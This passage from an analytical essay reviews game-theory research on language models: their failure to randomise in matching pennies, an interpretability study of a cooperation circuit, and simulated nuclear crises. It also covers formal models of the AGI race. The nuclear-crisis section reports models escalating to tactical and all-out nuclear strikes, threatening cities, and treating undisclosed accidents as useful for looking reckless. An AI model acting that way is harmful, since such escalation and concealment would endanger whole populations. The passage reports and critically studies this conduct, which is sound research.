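Lingyu Yang's *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?* (2025) separated the two steps differently, by offering models a random move in every round and recording whether they took it. In the game, each player has seven horses of different speeds and sends out one at a time, and the faster horse wins the round. If one player picks at random from the remaining horses, every possible match-up is equally likely whatever the other player does, so no plan the other player follows is better than any other. Both players picking at random is therefore an equilibrium.

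The two weakest of the five models mostly ignored the random suggestions. The stronger ones followed them much more when the prompt stated that random play was the equilibrium. That prompt tests whether a model takes good advice more than whether it would think of randomising itself. Against weaker opponents, the stronger models sensibly stopped playing randomly and exploited the opponents' habits. Each pair played only ten tournaments, too few to measure the effect precisely.

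### Looking for the cause inside the models

Yang and Zhang suspect that the cause is training: developers reward models for answering questions that have one correct answer, which teaches the models to commit to their best guess. The idea is plausible, but they didn't test it, for instance by comparing the same model before and after such training.

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) examined the internal workings of language models in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*. They had four models from the Llama and Qwen families play 50-round games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, where defecting is the dominant strategy, the three larger models cooperated in every round against copies of themselves when they had to answer immediately, while the smallest, Llama-3-8B, nearly always defected.

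They then measured which action was more likely at each stage of a model's processing. In Llama-3-8B, defecting was more likely throughout the first three quarters of the network. The probability of cooperating then rose to 95% near the end, before the last layer cut it to 39%. They could move the final probability of cooperating anywhere from 0 to about 93% by adjusting a single quantity partway through the network. The same late rise appeared in the two larger models they examined, but the last layer reduced it less.

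This mechanism depends on the names of the moves. When Lekeas and Stamatopoulos replaced "Cooperate" and "Defect" with "Circle" and "Square", the rise disappeared, and the larger models' cooperation fell from 100% to between 36% and 52%. This result doesn't explain the failure to mix, because the same adjustment had no reliable effect on matching pennies. The internal cause of that failure is still unknown.

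Their matching-pennies games do show how bad mixing hurts a player over many rounds. Although the prompt stated that the equilibrium was 50-50, Llama-3-8B drifted towards one action. The larger models chose each action about half the time, but did so by alternating. In a version with no randomness in the sampling, two copies of Llama-3-70B chose the same action as each other in every round, so the first won all 50. Each copy's overall frequencies matched the equilibrium exactly. The second copy had the record of play and its goal of mismatching in its input, yet it never broke the pattern.

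### Giving the same decision to many copies

The attackers in the two-site game differed from one another, so they could mix as a population even if none of them randomised. O'Neill's students also differed, so a player who learned that one student picked the Joker 72% of the time would have learned little about the next student.

Copies of one model vary much less in their choices. Foster compared pairs of replies to the same prompt, treating each reply as if it came from a separate user's copy. Without the tool, two copies playing Row chose the same action at least 90% of the time in every game for every model, except Gemini at k = 4. In equilibrium, they would agree half the time. With the tool, Haiku's, Luna's and Nemotron's copies agreed about half the time, but Gemma's still agreed in 93% of Row decisions at k = 4 and 98% at k = 8.

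Suppose the owners of a hundred pairs of sites like those in the two-site game ask the same model, in the same words, where to put their guard. If every copy answers A, an attacker who discovers one answer can strike B a hundred times and gain 100. If every copy answers B, the attacker can strike A each time and gain 300. If each owner instead randomized independently with the equilibrium probabilities, the attacker's expected gain would be 75. Each owner might think the model's answer sensible without seeing that the others had received it too.

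The remedy, when the probabilities can be calculated, is to calculate them outside the model, as the poker programs and ARMOR do, and to limit the model to at most drawing a number and acting on it. Foster recommends both prescribing the mix and supplying the tool, and the stated-probability results support this. For a 50-50 choice in which the model has no reason to favour either option, shuffling the options with a real random number before each prompt might even be enough, since the models so reliably pick the first.

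When nobody knows the right probabilities, auditing a model's repeated answers can show that it is predictable before an opponent finds out. The audit has to check the order of the choices as well as their totals, or it will miss the models that alternate between heads and tails.

### What a single choice can't show

Row is indifferent between its two choices in equilibrium, so choosing Top once is an error only if the opponent can predict it. The models in Foster's study become exploitable only because they keep giving the same answer to the same prompt. The estimates of the opponent's gain assume that the opponent has already seen five replies to that exact prompt from a commercial model, or twenty from a downloadable one. Few real opponents would know the exact wording, though they would hardly need it against Row at k = 8.

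Equilibrium play is not always the most profitable. Against Goeree and Holt's students at k = 8, a Row player who always chose Top would have earned 85 cents a game, compared with 79 for one who mixed evenly, as equilibrium requires. A Column player who always chose Right, as Gemini did, would also have earned more than one who played the equilibrium mix. The models' choices work well against students but would do badly against an opponent who had studied the models.

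Testing single choices also leaves out learning. Foster's models received no feedback on the opponent's choices, so the experiment can't show whether they would adjust their play when losing. The Llama game suggests that some models don't, but those models are much older. Foster leaves open whether real opponents would learn to exploit the newer ones.

A final difficulty is that matching pennies is a standard textbook example, so models may recognise it. Yang and Zhang gave their models a disguised version in which a startup chooses between a luxury and an affordable product and earns nothing if a hostile incumbent makes the same choice. The startup earns $10 million if it chooses luxury and the incumbent chooses affordable, and $15 million if it chooses affordable and the incumbent chooses luxury. If the incumbent wants to minimise the startup's payoff, the startup should choose luxury 60%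 of the time. The models considered mixing far less often than they did in matching pennies. In one reply, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose luxury because it reasoned that the incumbent would expect it to go for the $15 million. Its reasoning left out the possibility that the incumbent would anticipate this and choose luxury too.

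## Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Foster told the models the payoff for every outcome in matching pennies. Researchers who put language models in charge of imaginary nuclear powers usually don't specify payoffs, which makes the decisions more realistic but much harder to judge. In early experiments from 2024, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues found that all five models they tested escalated, sometimes to nuclear weapons (*Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts*), and another group found that models could be more aggressive than national-security experts in a US–China war game.

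In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play opposing leaders in a nuclear crisis of up to 40 turns.

### How Payne's simulation worked

Payne based the two states loosely on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Alpha has more nuclear warheads (1,944 to 347), and Beta has the larger army. On each turn, a model assesses the situation and its opponent's credibility, predicts the opponent's next action, and then chooses a public signal and an action, which need not match. Both sides choose at the same time and see each other's choices only afterwards.

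The models choose from 30 options described in words. Each option also has a number that the models don't see.

| Option | Number |
|---|---|
| Complete surrender | −95 |
| Return to the start line | 0 |
| All-out conventional war | 100 |
| Announcing that nuclear weapons are under consideration | 125 |
| Tactical nuclear strike on a military target | 450 |
| Threatening major cities and demanding surrender | 850 |
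| Nuclear attack on the capital and population centres | 1000 |

The side with the higher number gains territory in proportion to the gap, and a lead of five points wins the game outright. Each model can see what its opponent signalled and did over the last five turns. A nuclear action far beyond what the opponent signalled stays in the record for longer and fades by about 15% a turn.

The simulation also includes accidents. When a model chooses an option numbered 125 or higher, there is a 5% to 15% chance that the program replaces it with an option up to three steps higher. The program reports the accident only to the side whose action changed.

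Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Nine games had no deadline except the 40-turn limit. The other twelve ended after 12, 15 or 20 turns, and the side that held more territory at that point won.

### What the models did

In 95% of the games, at least one side chose an option numbered 450 or higher, which Payne counts as tactical nuclear use. In 76%, at least one side chose 850 or higher. The 95% may overstate how often anyone used a weapon, because the options at 850 and 950 are threats. It also counts whole games, and even the most aggressive model chose 450 or higher in at most 11% of its actions, according to the LessWrong post *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*.

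All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose 950 and 725, but accidents escalated those choices to all-out war.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins without a deadline | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Wins with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Games in which it reached 450 or higher | 86% | 64% | 79% |
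| Actions that matched its signal | 72% | 75% | 50% |

GPT-5.2's behavior changed most under a deadline. It reached 450 in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. On the last turn of a contest over mineral deposits, it reasoned that it was behind and had no turns left to recover, so it used a tactical nuclear weapon and won the game.

Claude's actions matched its signals 84% of the time at levels below 200, when little was at stake. Between 200 and 500, its actions exceeded its signals 70% of the time.

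No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, though losing models sometimes reduced the violence. The mildest action they chose was returning to the start line, which accounted for about 7% of actions. Payne suggests that training may have made capitulation harder to learn than escalation, or that the models treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

### What the models wanted

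Whether refusing to concede was a mistake depends on the payoffs. Payne assumes that a player would seek its state's security, with territory or power as a proxy, but notes that the code doesn't make this explicit.

If the models cared only about territory, the game would be zero-sum. The player with the higher number always takes more ground, so on any given turn a concession does worse than returning to the start line, whatever the opponent does. Equilibrium players would therefore never concede, which would explain why the models didn't, without any theory about training. The models couldn't see the numbers, but they could see territory change hands after every turn. Deterrence would have no role in this game, because it depends on an outcome that both sides dread, and a zero-sum game has none.

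Now suppose that a model's payoff also includes a penalty, c, for using nuclear weapons, whether or not the strike works. The model is losing on the final turn, and a nuclear strike would give it a probability p of winning. If winning is worth 1 and losing 0, striking has an expected payoff of p − c and holding back has a payoff of 0. When p is 0.8, striking is the best response if c is 0.5 but much worse than holding back if c is 5. We can't tell from GPT-5.2's decision to strike which of these cases it was in, just as we can't tell from Austria-Hungary's conduct in July 1914 what it wanted.

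The models' written reasoning offers some independent evidence. GPT-5.2 described nuclear use as "extremely dangerous" but the alternative as certain defeat, which suggests that it placed a high payoff on winning. However, Foster's models often worked out the equilibrium mix correctly and then didn't play it, so stated reasons are an unreliable guide to payoffs. Payne replies that his models had to write their assessments before choosing, and that their choices often followed from those assessments. He acknowledges, though, that in games without a deadline GPT-5.2 identified restraint as the reason it was losing and still continued with it.

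### Testing deterrence theory without payoffs

Some predictions of deterrence theory concern how behaviour changes with circumstances, so researchers can test them without a full payoff matrix. The most important of these predictions is that credible threats reduce escalation.

Payne counted 285 conditional threats, in which a model said what it would do if its opponent took a certain step. The opponent de-escalated on the next turn in 27% of cases. After actions at the nuclear level, which include mere signalling, the figure was 25%. For actions numbered 450 or higher, the paper gives the figure as 18% in one place and 14% (4 of 28) in another. Payne's *Shall we play a game?* (2026), a summary for general readers, wrongly gives 25% as the figure for tactical nuclear use.

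Payne concludes that nuclear threats rarely deterred, but these figures are a poor test of deterrence. A deterrent threat works if the opponent stays at its current level of escalation, yet Payne counts that as a failure. The figures also lack a baseline for how often opponents de-escalated when they faced no threat. If that rate was 10%, the 27% rate after threats would mean that threats worked rather well, but if it was 40%, threats made matters worse.

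GPT-5.2 often made threats and then did little, while Claude usually backed up its warnings, so Claude's threats should have worked better. They produced de-escalation 29% of the time, compared with 27% for GPT-5.2. But Claude made only 34 threats, so its true rate could be anywhere from about 15% to 45%, which is too wide a range to show whether more credible threats work better.

Payne also argues that high mutual credibility can speed up a conflict, based on the games that each model played against itself.

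| Game | Credibility of both sides | First nuclear-level action | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude against Claude | High | Turn 4 | 7 turns |
| GPT-5.2 against GPT-5.2 | High | Turn 6 | 40 turns |
| Gemini against Gemini | Low | Turn 1 | 9 turns |

The Claude game fits the argument, but the GPT-5.2 game contradicts it. Neither copy of GPT-5.2 went beyond announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration, and the game ran to the limit. The two copies of Gemini, which didn't trust each other, reached the nuclear level soonest. The three games also used different scenarios. They show at most that credibility doesn't guarantee restraint. That doesn't contradict deterrence theory, in which the effect of credibility depends on what a player is credibly expected to do.

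In the four games without a deadline, GPT-5.2's opponents expected it to hold back, and it lost all four. This fits the attack game from the discussion of nuclear crises, where a challenger attacks a defender that it expects to concede. But GPT-5.2 would have lost territory by holding back even if its opponents had not considered credibility, because the scoring rule gives territory to the side with the higher number.

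Backward induction predicts that the threat of later punishment won't restrain anyone on the last turn. Half of the deadline games ended within two turns of the deadline, and two ended with a decisive nuclear strike on the deadline itself. GPT-5.2's reasoning about having no later turn also fits the prediction. Payne concedes he can't fully separate the effect of deadlines from that of the scenarios, because the deadline games also had more desperate stories. Playing the same scenario with and without a deadline would be a much better test.

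The 46 accidents, spread over 18 games, might have tested Schelling's idea that a growing risk of disaster eventually makes one side give in. No model gave in. But the scoring declared a winner even after an all-out nuclear attack, so it's unclear whether any outcome counted as a disaster for the players. No model told its opponent that an escalation had been accidental, although the prompts suggested considering it. Some models reasoned that the accident had helped them by making them look reckless.

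### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked language models for single recommendations instead of running whole crises. The team, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, used 151 scenarios written by experts. Escalation is the subject of 76 scenarios, and there are 25 each on arms control, acquiring nuclear weapons, and stopping others from acquiring them. Varying the country and the wording produced 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered each prompt five times, giving about 380,000 answers.

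In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend not escalating, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear force. The combined share of nuclear threats and nuclear use ranged from 8% of answers for Baidu's ERNIE to 23% for Zhipu's GLM. Every model recommended nuclear use less than 2% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did.

This figure is a rate per decision, while Payne's 95% is the share of games with at least one nuclear use. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, or about 31 decisions between the two players. If each decision carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, 47% of games would include it at least once. The rest of the gap could come from the pressure of a continuing crisis, from the scoring, or from the threats that Payne counts as use.

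The answers also varied between runs. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts, and on 24% a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. This makes it risky to draw conclusions from a single game, and Payne's models mostly played each scenario against a given opponent only once. The variation is not evidence of a mixed strategy, since there is no evidence that the frequencies would keep an opponent indifferent.

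The country a model was advising affected its recommendations more than the wording of the prompt did. The models recommended nuclear threats or use 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Adding sentences about a threat to national survival and a possible nuclear strike raised the rate by at most 8 percentage points. Jensen and colleagues don't call the differences between countries a bias, because some may be strategically appropriate. In game-theoretic terms, countries with different payoffs should choose differently. In a follow-up check, a quarter of the answers for China cited its policy of not using nuclear weapons first.

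A model's behaviour in one kind of scenario poorly predicted its behaviour in another. Claude was among the least forceful models in a crisis but refused to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven did. Nearly all of the models' answers advised against acquiring nuclear weapons.

### Whether the game or the models caused the escalation

*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a small experiment that suggests escalation comes from the game's setup. League and Dawson, analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, had models play two nuclear powers with a border dispute. When the players set their own goals, they found ways out of the crisis, even after one side received extra tactical nuclear weapons. When that side was told to settle the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons. However, League and Dawson ran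 each version only a few times. They also let the players make any move instead of choosing from a menu, so their experiment differs from Payne's in more than one way.

Payne's scenarios pushed the players towards escalation. In one, players read that success "requires decisive nuclear action", and in another that backing down will cause a cascade of allies to defect. Payne answers that a recognisable historical setting helps models draw on existing knowledge, and that the same prompts produced very different behaviour from different models. Those differences show that the prompts didn't determine everything, but the prompts could still have made all three models more aggressive while leaving the differences between them intact.

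The scoring is harder to defend. According to Uncrowned Armory, Edward Geist of the research organisation RAND objected that it seemed to reward a small advantage when nuclear war broke out. Payne included another rule to preserve the importance of the nuclear threshold, but it gave players a reason to use nuclear weapons first. Until either side had used one, a threat against cities counted as 350 instead of 850. Against an opponent fighting an all-out conventional war, which counted as 100, the same threat therefore gained three times as much territory after the first nuclear use as before it.

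The LessWrong post adds that accidents could only escalate a crisis, and that Payne's totals include them. Payne states that accidents caused both of GPT-5.2's all-out attacks, so he is wrong to write that GPT-5.2 "proved willing" to go that far.

The models' training may also matter. Panda and Reddie, two specialists in wargaming, argue in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (2026) that published work on nuclear strategy focuses on threats and resolve and contains little about accepting defeat, so a model trained on it would be likely to escalate. They add that such games provide evidence about language models rather than about human leaders. Payne accepts that Cold War writing may have shaped the results, and says simulations need to be checked against known patterns of human reasoning. League and Dawson's models presumably learned from similar texts and still found peaceful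 ways out, so training can't be the whole explanation.

A fixed list of options can also leave out the best answer. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of their questions, models chose it in 14 of 24 arms-control answers and each time proposed conditional cooperation instead. Payne's eight concession options did not include an exchange of concessions like the one that ended the Cuban missile crisis, although his models could attach conditions to their public signals.

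Payne agrees that 21 games are too few for statistical confidence in all of his findings and says larger tournaments are needed. League and Dawson propose running one model a few hundred times in one scenario, varying only whether the model has a set goal and whether it chooses from a menu. They also suggest comparing models' play with calculated equilibria, which would require telling the models what each outcome is worth. The attack game would be a good place to start, because changing the defender's payoff from retaliating should change what the challenger does.

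## The race to build AGI as a two-by-two game

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most or all of the economically and militarily important thinking that people do. Companies in the United States, China and elsewhere are trying to build it, and many of the people involved say it could end in catastrophe. Whether two rivals can both slow down depends on how they rank the four combinations of racing and slowing down. Some analysts think the rankings form a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which neither side will slow down. Others think they form a Stag Hunt, in which both will slow down if each trusts the other to do so.

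### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) gave the first formal model of the race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if another team's AI works, and 0 after a disaster. Here e measures enmity between teams, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster.

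Suppose first that no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth se. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. In equilibrium the gain and the loss are equal:

se/µ = 1/n, which gives s = µ/(en), up to a maximum of 1

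With µ = 1 and e = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 1/2 in a race between two teams and 1/5 in a race between five, so the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 80%.

If every team knows every capability, the most capable team wins, but it has to keep the second team from overtaking it. Suppose it leads by Δ and chooses safety level s. The second team can overtake by cutting its own safety to just under s − Δ, for a payoff of about s − Δ, or it can let the leader win, for a payoff of s(1 − e). The payoffs are equal at s = Δ/e, and if the leader chooses a higher s, the second team does better by overtaking. A leader who is only slightly ahead therefore takes almost no precautions.

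| Chance of disaster with µ = 2 and e = 1 | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Teams know nothing | 0% | 60% |
| Each team knows its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team knows every capability | 42% | 67% |

Armstrong and colleagues found that ignorance is always safest, because teams that don't know the race is close have less reason to gamble. This is an argument against having rivals monitor each other, though Armstrong and colleagues concede that secrecy also makes agreements harder to reach. More teams usually mean more danger, except when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team seldom wins in a large field. With e = 0.5 and µ = 4, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 4.7% to 4.0%.

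In this model, when enmity is at its maximum, a disaster is no worse than losing to a rival. In later models, a disaster can be far worse than any defeat, and this change matters more than anything else in them.

### Two countries and two speeds

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that skimps on precautions. Exactly one country gets AGI first and receives a payoff of A, while the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the cautious country is first with probability x, which is below 1/2. If either country accelerates, both lose c, which stands for the risk of an uncontrolled AGI, its misuse, or war.

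To simplify the matrix, let M = (A + B)/2 be a country's average payoff in an even race, and let G = (0.5 − x)(A − B) be its average gain from the better odds that acceleration brings. The table shows one country's payoffs, and the other's are symmetric.

| | Other country holds back | Other country accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | M | M − G − c |
| **Accelerate** | M + G − c | M − c |

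If the other country accelerates, a country loses c whatever it does, so it does better by G if it accelerates too. If the other country holds back, accelerating gains it G but makes it lose c. When G = (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c, accelerating is therefore dominant and the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma. When G is smaller than c, the game is a Stag Hunt, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game.

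Take A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.3. M is then 6, and G is 0.2 × 8 = 1.6.

| | c = 1 | c = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerate while the other holds back | 6.6 | 5.6 |
| Both hold back | 6 | 6 |
| Both accelerate | 5 | 4 |
| Hold back while the other accelerates | 3.4 | 2.4 |
| Game | Prisoner's Dilemma | Stag Hunt |

So the title of the RAND report describes only one of its two cases. Even with restraint, somebody in this model still builds AGI, but with more care. This makes restraint look like a smaller sacrifice than it would be under a treaty that banned AGI altogether.

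### How sure each side must be

At c = 2, both countries holding back is an equilibrium, but so is both accelerating. Which choice is better depends on how likely a country thinks the other is to hold back. Call that probability q. Accelerating gains G for certain. Holding back avoids the cost c only if the other country holds back too, so it saves qc on average. Holding back is therefore better when

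q > (0.5 − x)(A − B)/c

With c = 2, the threshold is 1.6/2 = 0.8. A country that is 70% sure its rival will hold back should accelerate, and one that is 90% sure should hold back too. This threshold follows from Abraham and colleagues' matrix, though they don't calculate it.

| Cost of catastrophe, c | Confidence needed to hold back |
|---|---|
| 1.7 | 94% |
| 2 | 80% |
| 3.2 | 50% |
| 16 | 10% |

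The same formula gives the mixed equilibrium, in which each country holds back with probability 0.8. This is hard to take seriously as a prediction, because if c rose from 2 to 16, each country would hold back 10% of the time instead of 80%, so the two would race more often as the catastrophe became more frightening. This happens because, as in Chicken, each side's probability only has to keep the other side indifferent. The equilibrium is also fragile. A country that becomes 81% sure that its rival will hold back strictly prefers to hold back, and if the rival learns this, it too has more reason to hold back.

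The formula makes much better sense as a statement about beliefs, because the worse the catastrophe, the less assurance each country needs. Wagman (2026) makes the same point in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, arguing that it makes sense for a country to hold back only when it is sure enough that limits bind its rival too. But each side's confidence depends on the other's. If Washington suspects that Beijing is only 70% sure that Washington will hold back, it should expect Beijing to accelerate and so accelerate too, even if both governments would have preferred to hold back.

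### A race that lasts for years

In a real race, a country can respond to what its rival does. *IAEA Solution* (Abraham and colleagues, 2022), a draft paper on sharing technology in return for restraint, argues that static models such as the one by Armstrong and colleagues can't show whether the threat of mutual defection would keep both sides cooperating. It therefore adds a version with many rounds. In each round, there is a probability p that AGI does not arrive, in which case the countries choose again.

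Suppose that both countries hold back until one accelerates, and that both then accelerate for good. A country that breaks the agreement gets a head start of one round. If p is 0.9, AGI arrives in that round only a tenth of the time, so the head start is worth 0.1 × 1.6 = 0.16. The country still pays the full cost c, because both countries will accelerate until AGI arrives. If weaker AI systems earn the same in the meantime at either pace, holding back is an equilibrium whenever

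c > (1 − p)(0.5 − x)(A − B)

This holds easily at c = 1, where the one-round game was a Prisoner's Dilemma. Accelerating is the best reply to a rival that accelerates, so the threat is also credible, unlike the threat to retaliate in the nuclear attack game.

The result depends on the rival noticing in time. If a country could race in secret until it had AGI, p would effectively be 0 and the game would again be a Prisoner's Dilemma. Verification therefore matters even between countries that would cheat if they could, as in any arms-control treaty.

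Profits earned before AGI arrives can matter as much as the prize for building it. With p = 0.9, the countries can expect nine rounds without AGI. At c = 2, accelerating against a cautious rival is worse than caution by 0.4. If accelerating also earned 0.05 more per round from better products, the extra 0.45 would make it the better choice for countries that set their pace once and keep it. Abraham and colleagues point out that restraint is easier if caution earns more before AGI arrives. Caution may earn more if accidents frighten customers away, but a company that gets better models to market sooner will usually earn more.

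### When one side is ahead

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model a race to artificial superintelligence (ASI) in which one state can lead the other. ASI would greatly exceed people at virtually all economically relevant tasks. Each state can race or pause. Winning safely is worth 1, and seeing the rival win safely is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. If the ASI is uncontrolled, both states lose C. The winner avoids catastrophe with probability s, which is 1 if it paused and 0.85 if it raced. They base the 0.85 on surveys of AI researchers. The parameter σ sets how much luck affects the result.

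Take two evenly matched states with W = 1 and σ = 0.1. If both pause, each expects 0.5. If one races while the other pauses, the racer wins about 82% of the time, so it expects

0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C)

This falls below 0.5 once C exceeds about 1.6. If the rival races, racing too gives 0.425 − 0.15C. Pausing gives 0.182 − 0.1226C, because the state wins only 18% of the time and is exposed to the rival's mistakes the other 82%. Pausing is better only when C exceeds about 8.9.

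The second threshold is so high because pausing alone cuts the chance of catastrophe only from 15% to about 12%, while more than halving the chance of winning safely. In the RAND model, pausing alone doesn't reduce the danger at all, so no value of c, however large, makes holding back the best reply to a racer.

Roussel and colleagues sort the possible outcomes into four "worlds". In Preemption, the only equilibrium is for both states to race. In Trust, which is a Stag Hunt, both racing and both pausing are equilibria. In Safe Harmony both pause, and in Subversion the leader pauses while the laggard races. At parity, Preemption occurs when C is below 1.6, Trust when C is between 1.6 and 8.9, and Safe Harmony when C is above 8.9. Subversion requires a gap between the states. With C = 2, their formulas give the following results.

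| Leader's lead | Leader's chance of winning if both make the same choice | World |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | Trust |
| 0.1 | 73% | Preemption |
| 0.2 | 88% | Subversion |

With a modest lead, a mutual pause is no longer an equilibrium, because the laggard would probably lose a safe contest and has more to gain from cutting corners. With a larger lead, the leader is confident enough to pause whatever the laggard does, but the laggard still races. Roussel and colleagues write that the temptation to sprint peaks when states are evenly matched. Their formulas support this for the leader, but the laggard's temptation to race against a pausing leader grows with the gap. An article in Lawfare argues that a truce makes more sense the closer the contest is. The model supports this, since the C required for a mutual pause is lowest at parity.

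Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept an agreement on the pace of AI that leaves it permanently second. Under the RAND payoffs, China would get 2 from mutual restraint if it were certain to come second. By accelerating alone with a 30% chance of coming first, it would get 4.4 − c, or 2.4 when c is 2. It would therefore do better to accelerate, even though a catastrophe this bad was enough to restrain two equal countries.

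A smaller winner's advantage makes pausing easier. With W = 0.7 instead of 1, the two thresholds at parity fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. More luck also makes pausing easier, and with σ = 0.2 the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2. The larger σ is, the less an advantage in speed improves a state's odds of winning. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether ASI is possible, but in their formula one of the states always wins.

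They argue that the perceived value of C is rising, citing open letters, opinion polls and new government AI safety institutes, and conclude that a moratorium may be closer to states' self-interest than people assume. This evidence, much of it from 2023 and 2024, shows that more people are worried, but not that any government puts C above 1.6. Their "pause" is also milder than the moratorium they have in mind, because when both states pause, one of them still gets ASI and its benefits.

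### Prisoner's Dilemma or Stag Hunt

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that any arms-control agreement on superintelligence would be extremely unstable because breaking out of it would be too easy and tempting. In 2026 the commentator Hunter Ash argued that AGI differs from nuclear weapons because building it and "firing" it are the same act, so a country whose rival secretly built an aligned AGI, one that does what its makers want, would have nothing to retaliate with. Ash concluded that restraint makes sense only for someone who puts the probability of doom "well north of 50%".

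*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, an essay from August 2026, replies with a model in which that probability, p, appears explicitly. If nobody builds ASI, both sides get 0. If one side builds it, then with probability 1 − p it wins W and the other side loses W, and with probability p both get the doom payoff D, a large negative number. If both build, each has an even chance of being first, so the gains and losses cancel on average and each expects pD. A side that could build alone expects (1 − p)W + pD, which is worse than 0 when

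p > W/(W + |D|)

The game is a Stag Hunt above this crossover and a Prisoner's Dilemma below it. If doom is as bad as winning is good, the crossover is 50%, which is Ash's figure. If doom is nine times as bad, the crossover is 10%, and if it is 99 times as bad, 1%. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how much worse extinction is than defeat. Ash's figure follows if the two are about equally bad, but I doubt many readers would think so after a moment's thought.

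The essay concludes that an agreement is feasible, in the game-theoretic sense, once p is above the crossover. That is correct but easy to overrate, because feasibility at the crossover requires complete confidence in the other side. The model has the same structure as RAND's, with (1 − p)W in place of G and p|D| in place of c, so a side should hold back only if its confidence exceeds

(1 − p)W/(p|D|)

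| Probability of doom, if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good | Confidence needed to hold back |
|---|---|
| 10% | 100% |
| 15% | 63% |
| 20% | 44% |
| 50% | 11% |

The crossover doesn't depend on how bad it is to lose, as the essay also notes, but the confidence needed does. If losing were three times as bad as winning is good, the 44% in the table would become 62%. Aschenbrenner's fear of falling permanently behind is therefore a good reason to demand more assurance, but it can't turn a Stag Hunt into a Prisoner's Dilemma.

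Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, had reached a similar conclusion from two assumptions used to justify racing, that ASI would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states care above all about survival. If ASI is that powerful, they argue, a rival might go to war to stop its development, losing control of it would be fatal, and whoever controlled it could overthrow their own government. A state that cares most about survival should then prefer that nobody builds it. They call the game a "trust dilemma", another name for a Stag Hunt, and stress that verification need not be perfect, because cooperating never requires certainty that the other side will cooperate too.

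How far below depends on the payoffs. The paper's illustrative payoffs are 10 for mutual cooperation, 2 for defecting against a cooperator, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating against a defector. (Its matrix seems to list the column player's payoff first, since otherwise cooperating would be dominant.) With these payoffs, a player does better by cooperating if it is more than about 11% sure that the other will cooperate. But the paper also describes an American government that sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own ASI and a 20% chance that China will build one if America doesn't. The government considers these outcomes equally bad, so it builds. It would hold back only if it were more than 90% sure that China would too.

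Writing for lawyers and policymakers, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state. In a Stag Hunt, restraint is rational only for a state that is confident enough that the other will also show restraint. Their claim therefore depends heavily on their second article, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026), where they contend that outsiders can verify and audit limits on development.

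In Fortune (2026), Boris Babic and Brian Wong also compare AI competition to a stag hunt, but for a different reason. In their version, the reward for cooperating is partly avoiding mistakes, such as an escalation that begins with an exaggerated threat, and partly the gains from trade. A government that dismissed talk of human extinction could still accept this argument. Such a government could also, without contradiction, trade with its rival while racing it to AGI.

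### Who bears the catastrophe

In the RAND model, the catastrophe harms both countries, and either country can cause it in full by accelerating alone. Changing either assumption can change the game, even if A, B and x stay the same.

| Cost if one country accelerates | Cost if both accelerate | Who pays | Game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Both countries | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| 2 | 2 | Both countries | Stag Hunt |
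| 1 | 3 | Both countries | Chicken |
| 2 | 4 | Both countries | Holding back is dominant |
| 2 | 2 | Only a country that accelerates | Holding back is dominant |

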